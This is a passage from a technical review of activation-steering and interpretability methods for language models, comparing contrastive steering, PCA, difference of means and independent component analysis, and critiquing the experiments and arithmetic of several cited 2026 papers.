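and find its k leading eigenvectors, which are directions where the target class has large values and the other classes have small ones. The steering vector is the target's mean projected onto these directions. The number r sets the penalty on directions in which the other classes vary.

In the unbalanced example, take the four vectors with mean (2, 3) as the target class. Suppose that in the other classes the average squared value is 1 for cheerfulness and 40 for the topic, and the two are uncorrelated. With k = 1, the steering vector is 80 degrees from cheerfulness when r = 0, 30 degrees when r = 1 and 4 degrees when r = 3. A large enough penalty removes the topic without topic labels.

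The penalty can only remove a confound that also varies in the other classes. If every cheerful text used exclamation marks and no other text did, the method would treat them as part of cheerfulness. The penalty also doesn't always help, since tuning gave r = 0 for 7 of the 36 combinations of model and personality trait or emotion.

Massive activations can also create a confound, because the method averages the activations of all the tokens in a prompt. If the first token's vector has length 300 and the others have length 1, the first token contributes 15 to the average of a 20-token prompt but only 10 to that of a 30-token prompt. Differences in prompt length could outweigh any difference in meaning unless the analyst leaves out the first token.

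### A test with a planted topic

Xenos and colleagues tested the method by deliberately over-representing one topic in the data. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. They sorted the texts into five topic groups and built two datasets of equal size for each concept. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single group.

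With the skewed data, the simple difference from the grand mean had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic direction, so the topic accounted for 72% of the difference vector's squared length. The difference vector's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The contrastive vector had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction and scored 0.543, which was 88% of its score on the balanced data. Using the topic labels to remove the topic direction exactly gave a score of 0.583.

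This is good evidence that a topic can contaminate a difference of means and that contrast with other classes can remove most of that contamination. The test didn't include PCA. In the main AxBench comparison on Gemma-2-9B, PCA on the target class's own activations scored 0.53, difference of means scored 0.48, and the contrastive method scored 0.84. Asking the model to include the concept scored 1.03.

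### When PCA on differences worked best

PCA did much better in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026), which studied how the choice of source text affects steering. The researchers steered three models towards 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing to answer. They built each vector from 16 prompts and used another language model to judge whether the output showed the target and remained readable.

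The best source of activations was usually the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour. With this source, PCA on paired differences succeeded in 82.7% of cases in Gemma-2-9B, and difference of means in 76.7%. PCA on the target prompts alone succeeded in only 43.0%, so PCA relied heavily on the comparison with other prompts.

PCA's advantage shrank when the comparison prompts matched more closely. Ye and colleagues used tail subtraction, which subtracts the activation for the same final question and opening words of the answer, without the instruction to show the target behaviour. The table shows success rates for ordinary comparison prompts and for tail subtraction.

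| Model | Means, ordinary | PCA, ordinary | Means, tail subtraction | PCA, tail subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1% | 76.9% | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8% | 47.5% | 54.6% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.4% | 65.0% | 72.5% | 77.0% |

For difference of means, switching to tail subtraction helped more than switching to PCA. These results are best cases, since each score is the highest from a search over layers and steering strengths.

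The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different data. Xenos and colleagues deliberately gave the target class an uneven mix of topics. Ye and colleagues built both sides of each comparison from the same template and read a single token, so topic and length could differ less. They also report centring the differences. Centring removes whatever is the same in every pair, so PCA could succeed only if the strength of the target behaviour varied considerably between pairs.

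### Whether behaviour identifies a steering vector

If different methods produce different vectors that steer equally well, it's unclear which one represents the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no experiment on outputs can settle this. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the activation. A small steering vector changes the scores by about αJv. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

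J(v + v₀) = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect, as does v plus any multiple of v₀.

The algebra is correct, but two steps are missing. J has a row for each vocabulary token and a column for each coordinate, so it has far more rows than columns and may have no such v₀. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that J has a low effective rank, but that would only mean that some directions have a small effect, not that any have none.

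J also changes from prompt to prompt, while their definition of equivalence requires the same outputs on all prompts. Suppose a model has two coordinates, and its output depends only on the first for one prompt and only on the second for another. Each prompt has a direction that doesn't affect its output, but no direction leaves both outputs unchanged. Even if some directions had no effect on any prompt's output, the analyst could remove the ambiguity by choosing the shortest equivalent vector, which is unique.

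The experiments show approximate equivalence at most. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered two models towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, and added random vectors perpendicular to v. Classifiers then rated the traits in the output. The average effect size, which is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, was 0.12 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B, and anything below 0.2 is negligible by convention. But in a test that covered new types of prompt as well as the original type, the effect size for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 on the original type.

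The output scores also changed substantially when Qwen was steered towards formality. Adding v moved them by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. The two vectors are therefore not equivalent by the paper's own definition. Replacing v with a random vector moved the scores further, by 57.8, which the paper emphasises. But a replacement removes v's effect as well as adding a new one. If the two effects are at right angles, the expected distance is √(43.7² + 40.9²), or 59.9, so this comparison adds little evidence.

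Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared difference of means with PCA. The cosines between the two vectors were between −0.54 and 0.32, but the effect sizes for the difference in trait scores were all below 0.27. The negative cosines mean little by themselves because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. The trait scores could also be similar because neither vector had much effect.

There is good evidence that a vector can steer successfully without representing only the intended concept. In the planted-topic test, a vector that pointed mostly along the topic still scored 0.306, while unsteered text in the main AxBench comparison scored about 0.16. The stronger claim that infinitely many vectors are exactly equivalent remains unproved for real models.

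### A rank estimate limited by its sample

Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated how many directions have no effect. They collected activations for 200 prompts, computed the covariance matrix, counted the singular values above 0.01, and treated the remaining directions as the null space. The table gives the range over three layers. The last column shows the smallest null space that 200 prompts could produce.

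| Model | Coordinates | Directions counted | Null space, reported | Null space, recalculated | Smallest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 57–63 | 93.7–94.3% | 98.5–98.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 116–139 | 86.1–88.4% | 93.2–94.3% | 90.3% |

The reported percentages appear to contain an arithmetic mistake, because all six match a model with 1,000 coordinates instead of 4,096 or 2,048. Correcting them makes the null space look even larger.

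The sample size is a more serious problem. After centring, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions. Even if Llama used all 4,096 dimensions equally, this method would put at least 95.1% of them in the null space. A larger sample could raise the number of directions outside the null space, so the result is weak evidence about the model.

The count also depends on the cutoff. With a fixed cutoff of 0.01, doubling every activation quadruples the eigenvalues and can put more of them above it. Differences in scale may be one reason why Qwen's count is about twice Llama's even though Qwen has half as many coordinates. Elsewhere, the paper defines the cutoff as a fraction of the largest singular value, such as 1%, which makes the count sensitive to outliers. If the eigenvalues are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a 1% cutoff keeps about 100 directions. If a massive activation multiplied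 only the first eigenvalue by 100, the same cutoff would keep one.

A better count still wouldn't measure the null space of J, because the covariance shows where activations vary, not which directions affect the model's output. Suppose all the activations lie along the horizontal axis but the output depends only on the vertical coordinate. The covariance method would wrongly classify the vertical direction as null. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the space found from the covariance is the same as the null space of J.

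A sample-limited subspace can still be useful for steering. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied PCA to 200 centred differences between honest responses and sycophantic ones, which agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. They tried subspaces of 50, 100, 150 and 200 dimensions, although the last must include at least one arbitrary direction because 200 centred differences span at most 199 dimensions. They chose 100 or 150, depending on how well the subspace separated the two kinds of response, then enlarged or shrank activations more within the subspace than outside it. Across three models and three datasets, the strength setting had an average rank correlation of 0.92 with the intended change in behaviour, compared with −0.12 for difference of means. This supports using 100 to 150 dimensions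 in practice, but it doesn't show that sycophancy has that many dimensions.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) needs no labels or contrasting texts. It treats each activation as a mixture of independent sources and tries to recover those sources. It first centres and whitens the data, though whitening can magnify low-variance noise, as it can for SAEs. It then rotates the axes until the values along them are as non-Gaussian as possible.

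The second step is necessary because whitening doesn't determine the rotation. A whitened vector Z has the identity matrix I as its covariance. For any rotation Q, the rotated vector QZ has covariance QIQᵀ = I. Variances and correlations therefore provide no basis for choosing one set of axes over another.

If the data are Gaussian, nothing else can either. The density of a whitened Gaussian vector z in m dimensions is

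(2π)^(−m/2) exp(−‖z‖²/2),

which depends only on the length of z. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so the rotated data have exactly the same distribution. Even an unlimited sample would contain no information about the original axes.

Non-Gaussian sources do leave such information. Suppose two independent sources have variance 1 and the same excess kurtosis κ, which is kurtosis minus the Gaussian value of 3. A direction at an angle θ to the first source has excess kurtosis

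κ (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The expression equals κ along either source and falls to κ/2 halfway between them, so the sources are the most non-Gaussian directions. If κ is zero, the expression is zero at every angle.

A heavy tail is a warning sign in PCA, but in ICA it can be the mark of a selective feature. If a feature has the value 1 on a fraction p of tokens and 0 on the rest, its excess kurtosis is

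1/(p(1 − p)) − 6.

Excess kurtosis is 95 for a feature active on 1% of tokens. But a direction that picks out a single token in a million has an excess kurtosis of nearly a million, whether or not that token means anything. Independent heavy-tailed noise also produces false positives. ICA would return the coordinate axes, as PCA often does with such noise, and would score each axis as highly non-Gaussian.

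### ICA on three language models

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied the method to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million activations per layer from 10,000 documents. Their algorithm, FastICA, measures non-Gaussianity with the function log cosh, which grows roughly linearly for large values. A single extreme token therefore affects this measure much less than it affects kurtosis, which uses fourth powers.

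Large-norm tokens still made the algorithm slow and unstable, so Liu and Han first divided each activation by its norm. With a million activations, this raised the number of layers in which every component converged from 2 to 8 of GPT-2's 12. With 100,000 activations, the number was 7 with or without this step. They also accepted layers in which 95% of the components had converged, which raised the total to 10. If a layer missed that threshold, they halved the number of components and tried again.

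Massive activations still share a direction after rescaling. If one token in 1,000 has that direction, whitening gives those tokens a value of about 32 standard deviations along it, and the excess kurtosis along that direction is about 1,000. ICA would therefore probably still give them their own component.

To check whether people could understand the components, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each model. Annotators read each component's highest-scoring texts, proposed a label and tested it on new sentences. They labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence (44 in GPT-2, 43 in Gemma and 40 in Qwen). A second expert wrote further test sentences for those 127 and found full support for 121 labels and partial support for the other 6. That expert saw the original labels, which may have made agreement more likely. The audit also had no comparison group, such as SAE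 latents or random directions.

In SAEBench's automated tests, ICA performed about as well as published SAEs and better than PCA when a classifier could use only a few components. This suggests that non-Gaussian shape is a better guide to useful directions than variance. ICA was also better than the SAEs at disrupting one class of text without affecting others when researchers removed a small or moderate number of components. When they removed more, the SAEs did as well as ICA and sometimes better. ICA can't replace a large SAE dictionary, because it returns at most as many components as the model has coordinates.

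### A rare concept or a rare outlier

High kurtosis alone doesn't separate concepts from outliers, as these components from the audit show.

| Model | Label | Excess kurtosis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The word "after" | 298 | High |
| Qwen | Memorised string in a code snippet | 184 | Low |
| Gemma | Apostrophe with unknown pattern | 75 | Unclear |
| GPT-2 | Gaming language | 31 | High |
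| Gemma | UK civic information | 6.8 | High |
| Qwen | None | 0.5 | Unclear |

Very low kurtosis is more informative. Of the eight components that the annotators couldn't label, six had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less. Some of these may be leftover noise, since ICA returns a full set of components even when no selective directions remain.

Among the remaining components, kurtosis mostly reflects how local a pattern is. Liu and Han measured how many preceding tokens each component needed before it responded. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Ranking components by kurtosis would therefore favour single words over broad subjects, even when both are real concepts.

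The best evidence that a component follows a concept is how it responds to new sentences. The gaming component scored 21.5 on advice about fighting a dragon in a video game and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner. A component that had only picked up one memorised string shouldn't respond to different wording with the same meaning.

Another check is to fit ICA again on different documents. The sample averages 100 tokens per document, so one repetitive document could supply enough similar activations to create a component. That component should disappear in a second sample. A component based on massive activations would probably pass both checks, because massive activations recur across texts. An analyst could detect it by saving the length of each token's activation vector before rescaling and checking whether the component is active only on the longest vectors.
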